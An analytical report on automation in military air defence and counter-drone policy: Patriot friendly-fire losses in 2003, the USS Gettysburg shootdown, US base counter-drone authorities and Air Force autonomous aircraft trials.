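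In either mode, the computer first classifies what the radar detects. Patriot uses an object's flight profile and other signs, including whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The ROE then set what the crew may do based on that classification. For instance, a battery might have no authority to fire at aircraft but be free to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. If the software changes an object's classification from one to the other, it changes what the crew may do, even though the ROE are the same.

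On Aegis ships, crews write more of the conditions themselves, in if-then rules called "doctrine statements" that they load in advance. The conditions can include a contact's range, speed, height, heading and identity. The response can range from an alert to firing without a further order. A captain can switch statements on and off as the threat changes, so the same ship may use cautious settings near a busy port and almost automatic ones the following night.

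How long an operator has to decide depends mostly on the target. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a ship's crew first detects a low-flying missile at 25 kilometres and wants to hit it no closer than 5. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers those 20 kilometres in 80 seconds. If the radar takes 10 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor takes 10 to reach the missile, the crew has 60 seconds to decide. Against a missile flying at 750 metres a second, they have about 7.

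The crew can use the available time to approve a launch in a semi-automatic mode, but they may have much less time to veto one in an automatic mode, because the ship can fire as soon as the conditions are met. After that, they can only try to stop the missile in flight. In US air defence, the order for this is "hold fire", which stops new launches and calls for destroying missiles already in the air. "Cease fire" also stops new launches but lets missiles already in the air continue.

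### The Tornado

The clearest public account of the first aircraft lost to Patriot in 2003 is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The board had British and American witness statements, the wreckage and the aircraft's data recorder.

Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two Tornado bombers were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery in the area was protecting ground troops from ballistic missiles. Its ROE also allowed it to fire in self-defence. The sequence was as follows:

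1. The second Tornado began its descent, and its flight profile then met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.
2. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The aircraft should also have been able to answer in an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.
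3. A symbol on the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado, which was at just under 18,000 feet.

A separate US Central Command report gave the range as 25 kilometres, according to FlightGlobal.

The Patriot crew followed their ROE. The board blamed the rules, which it found "not robust enough" to keep a friendly aircraft from being misclassified and then shot down in self-defence. The board did not specify in its public summary exactly what was missing. But the sequence of events suggests that the self-defence rule added very little to the software's own test, because the crew could judge intent to be hostile and fire once the computer had classified something as an anti-radiation missile.

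The label came from very broad criteria. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria could miss an unfamiliar missile. Apparently nobody made that trade-off for this war before the battery deployed, although someone could have.

The crew's training made matters worse. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and drilled them more on generic threats than on false alarms. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. FlightGlobal describes the operators as "newly trained", while the board called them "fully trained". Both may be true, which would suggest that the standard for full training may have been low.

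The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was operating on its own, not that it fired automatically. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. A fuller picture of the airspace would probably have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Planners had also drawn up the procedures for returning aircraft without considering where the Patriots were and where they could fire.

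After the software misidentified the aircraft, the crew fired the missile. The people who had set the criteria, the rules of engagement and the return route had given the crew little reason to hesitate.

### The order to bring launchers to ready

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an additional check before any more missiles were fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the engagement mode on automatic. The computer could still order a launch, but no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready.

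This improvised safeguard failed in the next incident, which Hawley reconstructs. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track on the radar. The tactical director, the officer controlling several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

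The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that turns on its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys its target by colliding with it. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 fighter in the area, and the collision killed the pilot.

The automation did much more than it had with the Tornado. It produced the false target, selected it for engagement and fired, without anyone on the ground deciding to shoot. The tactical director unknowingly removed the last barrier to firing because he either did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. The directive's later rules on displays are meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

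An Army board later recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair hindsight, since the crews in both incidents did what their training and commanders had encouraged them to do. An abort was technically possible, but the director would have had to work out, while the missile was in flight, that his order had launched it and that the track was false.

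After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific authorisation for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the change nearly took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

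Hawley does not discuss how the ban fitted with a unit commander's right of self-defence. Field commanders changed the rules twice during the short campaign, first with a switch setting and then with an order, but neither change fixed the software's classifications.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success in an unclassified summary of its inquiry into the system. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

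This ratio matters more than it might seem. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile and never misses a real one. This error rate is invented, but the counts are the board's:

- false alarms: 41,000 ÷ 1,000 = 41
- real missiles: 9
- share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ (41 + 9) = 18%

The software would correctly identify 99.9% of friendly flights, yet a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong about four times in five. For nine alarms in ten to be real, the software could misidentify only one of the 41,000 flights.

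The same software would be very trustworthy in a war where an enemy fired 900 missiles while friendly aircraft flew only 1,000 sorties. There would be one false alarm for 900 real ones, and a crew that stopped to question each alarm might be killed. The Defense Science Board similarly noted that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq in 2003.

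Adding an IFF check would help little, because Patriot already used a missing IFF reply as one of its reasons for classifying something as a missile. For the check to cut the 41 false alarms to about two, 95% of friendly aircraft would have to answer, and their answers would have to be unrelated to the original errors. The Defense Science Board also found that the encrypted IFF performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.

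Counting flights also understates the chances for error, because several of the about 60 Patriot batteries deployed could detect the same aircraft. The board estimated that possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. With 2 million sightings, even an error rate of one in a million would produce two false alarms.

Any one crew, though, would rarely see an alarm. The 50 alarms in the example, spread over 60 batteries, come to less than one per battery in a month. Most crews would never see enough alarms to learn how often the computer was wrong.

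### Why retraining fell short

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and improving the links between air-defence systems. It found that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It also wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's main actions, supported by new software, displays and training. The British air force commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry asked for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

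In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The losses did not surprise Hawley, who had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper. He recounts that a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

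Hawley credits the Army with several changes. It accepted that the system is not always right, which he thinks may be the most important change. It also added more oversight of decisions to fire. Trainers began to include situations like those of 2003 and to teach operators how to question the computer's classification.

But the Army mostly added the new material to old courses and did not make training much longer. Its personnel system also moved people out of operating jobs before they mastered them. Before the war, crews had proved themselves mainly through rote drills, and Hawley thought the Army in 2017 was still far from replacing these with difficult cases that required judgment. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

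The Army could fix those problems with time and money. Hawley also argues, more pessimistically, that people are very bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. They have little to do, so their attention drifts and they lose track of the wider situation. Their skills fade because they rarely use them. When something goes wrong, they have to understand it and take over within seconds. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which a person is most needed are difficult to rehearse. Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for this job.

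If he is right, even a well-trained operator who can stop the system is a weak safeguard. He complains that the military has accepted little more than "a warm body" at the console as "positive human control", an older requirement that was never clearly defined. He argues that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Hawley gives no failure rates, and he has an interest in showing that his early warnings were correct. But the Defense Science Board independently found that operators had too little control and too much trust in the software. Hawley would keep automatic fire, which he considers necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system, and he wants engineers to test prototypes with expert operators while there is still time to change the design.

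### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

More than 20 years after the Patriot losses, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. The ship was the air-defence commander for the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group, which was fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation report in December 2025.

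Gettysburg had rejoined the carrier on 18 December 2024 after working elsewhere. The ship had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the strike group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A shortage of refuelling ships had earlier cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's crew did not help plan the carrier's strikes on Yemen on the night of 21 December and did not properly understand how the aircraft would return.

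Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the data link ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down for about three hours that night. The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised the captain of Gettysburg, who called his superiors to voice concern. Later, as the jets returned, the ship's crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

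While the watch in the ship's combat information centre was changing over, a helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage. At the same time, the ship's IFF malfunctioned, and a radar plane overhead had trouble with its own radar. The returning jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

Within about a minute, Gettysburg fired one SM-2 missile at each of two jets. The two people in the first jet ejected before it was hit. The second missile missed its target by about 100 feet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

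Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain, who could have intervened, gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. Both launches came within about a minute, so a faster order would probably not have saved the first jet. It might have stopped the second launch, and it would have protected the third jet if the crew had gone on to fire at it.

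The published accounts describe the captain deciding to fire, so this does not seem to have been automatic fire like the shot that hit the F/A-18 in 2003. They do not specify which Aegis doctrine statements were active or what weapons control status applied. The automation contributed by giving people a false picture. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were working. The watch team did not know that the IFF had failed. It had failed repeatedly during the deployment, but nobody had properly reported this up the chain of command.

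The Gettysburg crew gave too much weight to the absence of a friendly label. In one respect this was the reverse of the mistake in the Tornado case, where the Patriot crew trusted a label that identified a threat.

According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), investigators placed most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only human and organisational causes: too little joint training, a failure to challenge mistakes aboard the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group.

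This summary is incomplete. On the day the Navy published it, officials told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed is also hard to reconcile with its own description of the failed IFF and radar. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, describes a similar pattern. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with a tanker in 2017, the Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

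The human failures were still serious. The captain had other information that pointed to friendly aircraft, and working software might not have cleared up the crew's confusion about the plan. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also took some responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. So a more senior commander could have seen that the ship's automation was unreliable and tightened the rules for firing, or kept the ship out of that role until it was ready.

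The War Zone reports that the Navy has since started 15 training initiatives. Navy officials would not say what discipline followed. The War Zone and Air Force Times report that the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025, although the released investigation does not name him.

### The war with Iran in 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. The same day, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences, which were facing Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that US congressional researchers later listed the jets as friendly-fire losses.

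People familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 of shooting down the US jets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, although the term "air defences" might suggest a ground battery such as Patriot. If they were right, a pilot probably fired the missiles, and the incident offers little evidence about automatic modes or classification software. Central Command declined to comment on the Kuwaiti aircraft during its investigation and does not appear to have published a final account.

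A US F-16 crashed into the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and Central Command is investigating whether friendly fire brought it down, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter* reports that rescuers recovered the pilot in good condition near the coast of Oman. If a US ship or battery did fire, investigators will need to establish which mode it was in and what its screens showed.

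## Drones over bases: rules changed after the equipment was fielded

The 2003 rules let Patriot crews fire too readily. By contrast, the department gave guards at many domestic bases jammers and other equipment to counter small drones, but the guards lacked approval to use it. The law governing its use is public, and the department's inspector general has examined how officials applied that law, but most of the internal rules are secret.

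### Permission to act at home

US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so anyone who jams one, takes it over or shoots it down may break federal laws on aircraft sabotage, air piracy, computer fraud or wiretapping. In December 2016 Congress made an exception for the Defense Department, usually called section 130i (*Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* in the U.S. Code). It lets the Secretary of Defense authorise troops, civilian staff and contractors with security duties to track a drone, warn its operator, jam it, seize control of it or destroy it with "reasonable force".

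They may do this only to protect a "covered" site or asset. It must be in the United States and relate to a listed mission, such as nuclear deterrence or air defence. The Secretary must also have identified it through a risk assessment, in consultation with the Secretary of Transportation. The department must coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it issues guidance that might affect aviation safety.

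The law does not name the officer who approves a particular engagement. In practice, officials first approve the equipment for use at a site, often after a long wait, and a commander there then decides whether to act against a given drone. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) points out that bases without covered status still have the right of self-defence. Overseas, the standing rules of engagement (ROE) apply instead of section 130i.

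| | Section 130i, US base | Self-defence, US base | Base overseas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Covered sites only | Every base | Wherever the ROE apply |
| What justifies force | A threat to the site's safety or security | A hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent | The same, or membership of a force declared hostile |
| Which equipment | What officials have approved for that use | What the rules or the Secretary have approved | Any lawful weapon that no superior has restricted |

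The inspector general found that a May 2020 memorandum required officials in the United States to buy a system, field it and test it in an operational setting before they could apply for approval under section 130i. They also had to consult the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, before applying. This order made some sense, because reviewers need evidence of what a jammer does in a real setting. But a base could pay for equipment, install it and then wait months for permission to switch it on, or never get permission at all.

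The inspector general found that "a large percentage" of installations had no operational approval, but the public version of the report gives no figure. He counted more than 20 policy documents, some of which contradicted each other. The Pentagon's policy office and the military services kept different lists of covered sites. Officials within one service disagreed about which equipment the law allowed, so some might never have applied for approval. The guards at a Navy shipbuilding office in Newport News were contractors, whom the law did not then allow to operate the equipment even at a covered site.

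A spokesman for the department's counter-drone task force told DefenseScoop (2026) that some of this information was 18 months old and left out the task force's recent work. He did not dispute the findings. In an earlier strategy on small drones, the Department of Defense had admitted that its first rush to deploy equipment produced "many non-integrated, redundant solutions".

### Langley and Tower 22

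Unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, home to F-22 fighters, on 17 days in December 2023. The Pentagon later confirmed the incursions and said they did not appear to show hostile intent, according to The Hill's *Pentagon confirms ‘incursions’ of unauthorized drones over Air Force base*. A base spokesperson quoted by Task & Purpose had already said the same, but added that anything in restricted airspace could endanger other flights.

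On that reading, the guards had no grounds to shoot in self-defence. A danger to flights might have met the looser test in section 130i, but only at a covered site with approved equipment. At a hearing in April 2025, members of Congress complained that the episode had paralysed commanders and forced the Air Force to move F-22s elsewhere, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Many US Bases Still Lack Sufficient Tech to Track Drone Incursions*. Permission to shoot was only part of the problem, as Pentagon officials told them that the military still couldn't reliably identify, track and engage such drones.

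The evidence on what the guards saw is weak. *Witness Statements Reveal Alarming 'Drone' Incursions Over Langley Air Force Base* (Warfel and Sharp, 2024), published in a niche outlet, quotes a guard whose handheld jammer "failed to register" one object, but the statement does not establish what the object was.

General Gregory Guillot, who commands US forces in North America, described another gap. Drones with side-looking sensors could watch a base from outside its perimeter, and "under the current authorities, we can't address that", he said in The War Zone's *Drones Over U.S. Bases May Be Threatening Spy Flights*. The Pentagon counted about 350 drones over nearly 100 installations in 2024, according to WTOP (2025). The chairman of the April hearing blamed a coordinated effort by adversaries. Another member, in the House Oversight Committee's summary, complained that careless hobby and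 commercial flights distract from real threats. Both could be right about different drones, which makes it hard for a guard to decide how to respond to any one of them.

An attack drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 people at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, on 28 January 2024. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the Army's investigation report, which is more than 4,500 pages long, but the Army withheld over half of it. At 5:31 a.m. an unknown object approaching from the south appeared on the radar screen. The watch team was following a landing US drone with its main camera. Four minutes later the attack drone hit the living quarters.

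Investigators found failures at each stage:

- The radar detected the object but could not classify it as a drone. Crew members said they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought too distant to matter.
- Nobody tried to identify the object. Officials had first suggested that the crew mistook it for the returning US drone, but preliminary findings reported by The Spokesman-Review undercut that explanation.
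- An enlisted leader, not an officer, was in charge of the night shift, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".
- The base had only electronic defences against drones. Four months earlier, Army Central, the headquarters for the region, had refused it a system that could shoot drones down. The headquarters also refused a better radar.

The Post's account does not mention any rule of engagement that stopped the crew from acting. The order that would most obviously have saved lives was to take cover, which requires no permission to fire. Tower 22 is therefore a good argument for delivering equipment faster and improving training, but a poor one for loosening the rules on force. Afterwards, the Army cut night shifts from 12 hours to eight, sent more leaders and added training.

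### New rules in 2025

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed a classified counter-drone strategy in December 2024. According to Air University, its public summary promised better detection and tracking. By April 2025 officials were simplifying the consultation with other agencies that section 130i requires. But a rear admiral told Congress that month that troops in a new defence zone on the Mexican border "don't have 130i".

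On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed an order that created a federal task force on drone threats and told the FAA to set up a process for restricting flights over critical sites, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Airspace Sovereignty* (2025). On 27 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office with Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which later responded to the inspector general.

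Hegseth made the largest change to the rules for using force in a memorandum dated 8 December 2025. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* says the memorandum consolidated about ten older ones. Commanders may now act against drones beyond the fence line and treat unauthorised surveillance as a threat. They judge each case on the "totality of circumstances", and the department deliberately left out detailed criteria for engagement. Each commander had 60 days to write procedures for their own base.

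This addressed Guillot's complaint almost exactly. The current text of section 130i doesn't mention a fence, and it leaves the Secretary to define "threat" in consultation with the Secretary of Transportation, so at least some of the old limits seem to have come from the department's own policy. Like ROE overseas, the new test relies on commanders' judgment, but it gives them less guidance on hard cases, such as a hobbyist filming from a public road.

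Congress amended section 130i ten days later. The law now allows trained contractors to operate the equipment, which removes the obstacle at Newport News. It lists eleven kinds of mission that can qualify a site, up from the nine the inspector general had counted. One of the additions lets the Secretary include other closed sites individually if they are critical to national defence. The authority expires at the end of 2030.

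In January 2026 the inspector general recommended a single policy with a standard application process, and the Secretary of the Army agreed. The public fact sheet on the December policy does not mention the 2020 requirement to buy equipment first.

### The memorandum of 28 September 2026

Hegseth's next memorandum dealt with the approvals that come before anyone uses the equipment. "The Department will take down barriers so our warfighters can take down drones," he wrote, as quoted by Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. ExecutiveGov and the department's own release, reprinted as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, describe the main devices:

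- Officials must count delay as an operational risk and weigh it against the risk of using the equipment. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force.
- Where tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues.
- A service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must also use other agencies' earlier approvals and test results to speed up comparable decisions.
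- Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Passive sensors and other equipment that is not a weapon will not need extensive review.
- If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the applicant must notify the Secretary's office. Silence does not count as approval.

The memorandum also calls for faster "authority to operate", which is approval to run software on the department's networks. Hegseth wants this approval to take days or weeks instead of months.

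The department's release states that none of this changes the policies and procedures for operational use, including those under section 130i. A faster safety review can therefore give a commander a working jammer sooner, but it does not make the base a covered site or change what justifies switching the jammer on. The memorandum acknowledges that buying or delivering a system does not count as success until operators have the permissions, training and staff to use it lawfully and safely.

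Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". The correction was narrower, removing references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned-systems programmes, including a line about that lawyer's help in coordinating a "fielding review". Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Vincent's account does not suggest that the reviews have ended.

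### A rule that did not exist

Hegseth complained of "self-imposed restrictions", and an earlier restriction of this kind rested on a misunderstanding of policy. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of capabilities and requirements at the joint counter-drone office, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point" to authorise an engagement. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, called him "simply wrong" in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

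Allen argued that Directive 3000.09 contains no such requirement and exempts this sort of defence even from senior review. The mistake could have had practical effects, because an officer who sets requirements influences what companies build. Suppose 20 drones reach a base within a minute and an operator needs six seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve ten, and the other ten get through. A supervised automatic mode would let the operator watch all 20 engagements and stop any that looked wrong, though with little time to think.

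Allen is right about the directive, but the exemption for base defence covers only sudden or massed attacks. A single drone that hovers and films, as some may have done at Langley, is not obviously attacking. A gun that fired on it automatically might therefore still need senior review, though an automatic jammer would not. Allen also wrote that no other department policy required a human in the loop, but outsiders can't fully check that for bases in the United States because most of the counter-drone documents are secret.

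### Speed and the people nearby

Repeating an identical safety review wastes time, and a base with a jammer it can't use has very little protection. But some risks depend on location. A jammer that harms nobody at a desert range could interfere with aircraft beside a civilian airport, and a bullet that misses a drone could hit people nearby. The memorandum allows a new review after a "material change", so someone has to recognise that a new location counts as one. That person will also know that a refusal requires a signed explanation to the task force.

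According to an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, operators near El Paso, Texas, fired a laser at party balloons in February 2026 without coordinating with the FAA, and the authorities closed the airspace. One incident described in a column is not enough to establish an error rate. But the operators both misidentified the target and failed to warn the people responsible for other aircraft, and a quicker equipment review would not have fixed either problem.

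Whether faster approval is worth the risk depends on numbers that nobody has published. Suppose 100 bases are waiting for equipment that would stop half of drone attacks, and each base has a 1% chance a year of a damaging attack. Approving the equipment six months sooner would prevent 100 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 attacks. If faster approval gave each base a 0.5% chance of an equally serious accident during those months, it would cause 0.5 accidents, twice the harm it prevented. If the yearly chance of attack were instead 4%, faster approval would prevent one attack and do more good than harm.

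Better evidence may come from the public reports that section 130i now requires, in which the department must describe each use of the authority and say whether anyone destroyed a drone improperly. The inspector general had also planned to evaluate how the services were carrying out the task force's policy. In June 2026 that project became the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), which focuses more on whether the equipment works together than on whether guards know when they may use it.

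## Air Force trials of people working with autonomous aircraft and planning software

The Air Force decided before the first missile shot from its new autonomous aircraft that a person would choose whether to fire, whereas guards at US bases received counter-drone equipment before they had approval to use it. Trials since 2020 show how the service wants people and software to share the work of air combat. Most of the public evidence comes from press releases and news reports, and officials have classified some of the results.

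### What teaming means in practice

A team of this kind has four jobs to divide: flying the aircraft, assigning its tasks, deciding to release a weapon, and taking over when the software or radio link fails. With an ordinary armed drone, a pilot on the ground flies by remote control and also fires. In the arrangement that the Air Force is now testing, a pilot gives a broad instruction, software works out the flying, and a person approves the shot. The trials divided the jobs like this:

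| Trial | Who flies | Who assigns tasks | Who decides to fire | If software or link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, simulated air combat (2020) | Software | Organisers set one task, winning the fight | Software | Nobody is at risk |
| X-62A, a converted F-16 (2022–23) | Software | The test team | No real shots | A pilot aboard switches the software off |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft (2025–26) | Software | A pilot in another aircraft, or an operator on the ground | A human operator | Not explained when the Air Force announced the first shot |
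| DASH, planning software (2025–26) | Nobody; it is a planning exercise | Commanders and battle managers | People choose among the plans | People plan by hand |

### AlphaDogfight

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, started with the dogfight, a close fight in which the pilots can see each other's aircraft. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by one of the competing teams, explains that DARPA chose dogfighting because pilots have to master its manoeuvres before they move on to harder missions, such as escorting other aircraft. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the competition as preparation for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, which aimed to increase trust in combat autonomy. DARPA first wanted to know whether software could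 learn basic manoeuvres.

The competing team's software used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts itself according to how well they score. The team trained several programs for different parts of a fight, and another to choose among them as the fight developed. For practice, competitors flew against simple opponents from DARPA, each other's software and expert fighter pilots.

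In August 2020, software from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat seven rivals and then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot five fights to none, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

The pilot was at a large disadvantage because Heron's software had perfect information about the position and movement of both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat (Aviation Today, 2020). Heron also won by flying straight at its opponents and shooting, a difficult move that fighter pilots rarely use, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which also competed. A head-on pass risks a collision, which harms nobody in a simulator. DARPA needed rules about safety as well as skill to fly such software in a real aircraft.

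### Software in a real F-16

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA (2023) reported that software from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew it in the first tests. Using VISTA let the programme skip a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more.

The first AI flights, in late 2022, did not include dogfighting. The software flew defensive manoeuvres before offensive ones, and in September 2023 it fought a crewed F-16 for the first time. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights and describes exchanges at 1,200 miles an hour with the aircraft less than half a mile apart.

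The software had to comply with two groups of rules, according to a programme update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024). The first, on safety, required staying within the speeds and stresses that the aircraft can bear and avoiding the ground and other aircraft. The second, which the Defense Department called "ethical requirements", covered combat training rules, the zones in which a weapon may engage, and clear avenues of fire, meaning nothing else is in the way of a shot.

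Most of these rules concern distance, angle and speed. The exercise had already settled whether the other F-16 was hostile, so the flights did not test the kind of judgment that went wrong in the Patriot cases.

The teams could deal with violations before, during or after a flight. Johns Hopkins APL monitored the software's compliance with safety and training rules before a later flight that carried the Secretary of the Air Force. During a flight, the safety pilots could disengage the AI with a control independent of it. Afterwards, developers could correct the software and fly it again within hours, which the Air Force Research Laboratory credits to the aircraft's safety trip system.

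DARPA reported no violations of the training rules during the test campaign, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flew, reported that the safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights.

Completing 21 flights without a violation is a good record, but the sample is small. Software with a 13% chance of breaking a rule on each flight would still have about a 5% chance of completing 21 flights without a violation (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). The developers also revised the software over the course of the flights, so the record does not measure the reliability of a single finished version.

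The public can't judge how well the software fights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, declined to give the results of the first dogfights because they were classified. Fortune (2024) reported that some versions were already beating human pilots after about two dozen similar flights, but it gave no scores.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

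The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. Its two models are General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which followed in October. The companies run the first tests, evaluators at Edwards Air Force Base independently check the results, and an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada works out how to use the aircraft, according to Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025).

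Weapons tests began with flights carrying inert missiles. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, announced in February 2026 that a YFQ-44A was making these flights, according to FlightGlobal's *USAF begins weapons integration on Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototype*. The Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies in June, before either model had fired a weapon, and announced the first shot in July.

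In that test the YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a virtual target over the Mojave Desert. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* calls the missile live, but an Air Force spokesperson, the better source on this point, told Stassis (2026) that it was inert, as reported in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*.

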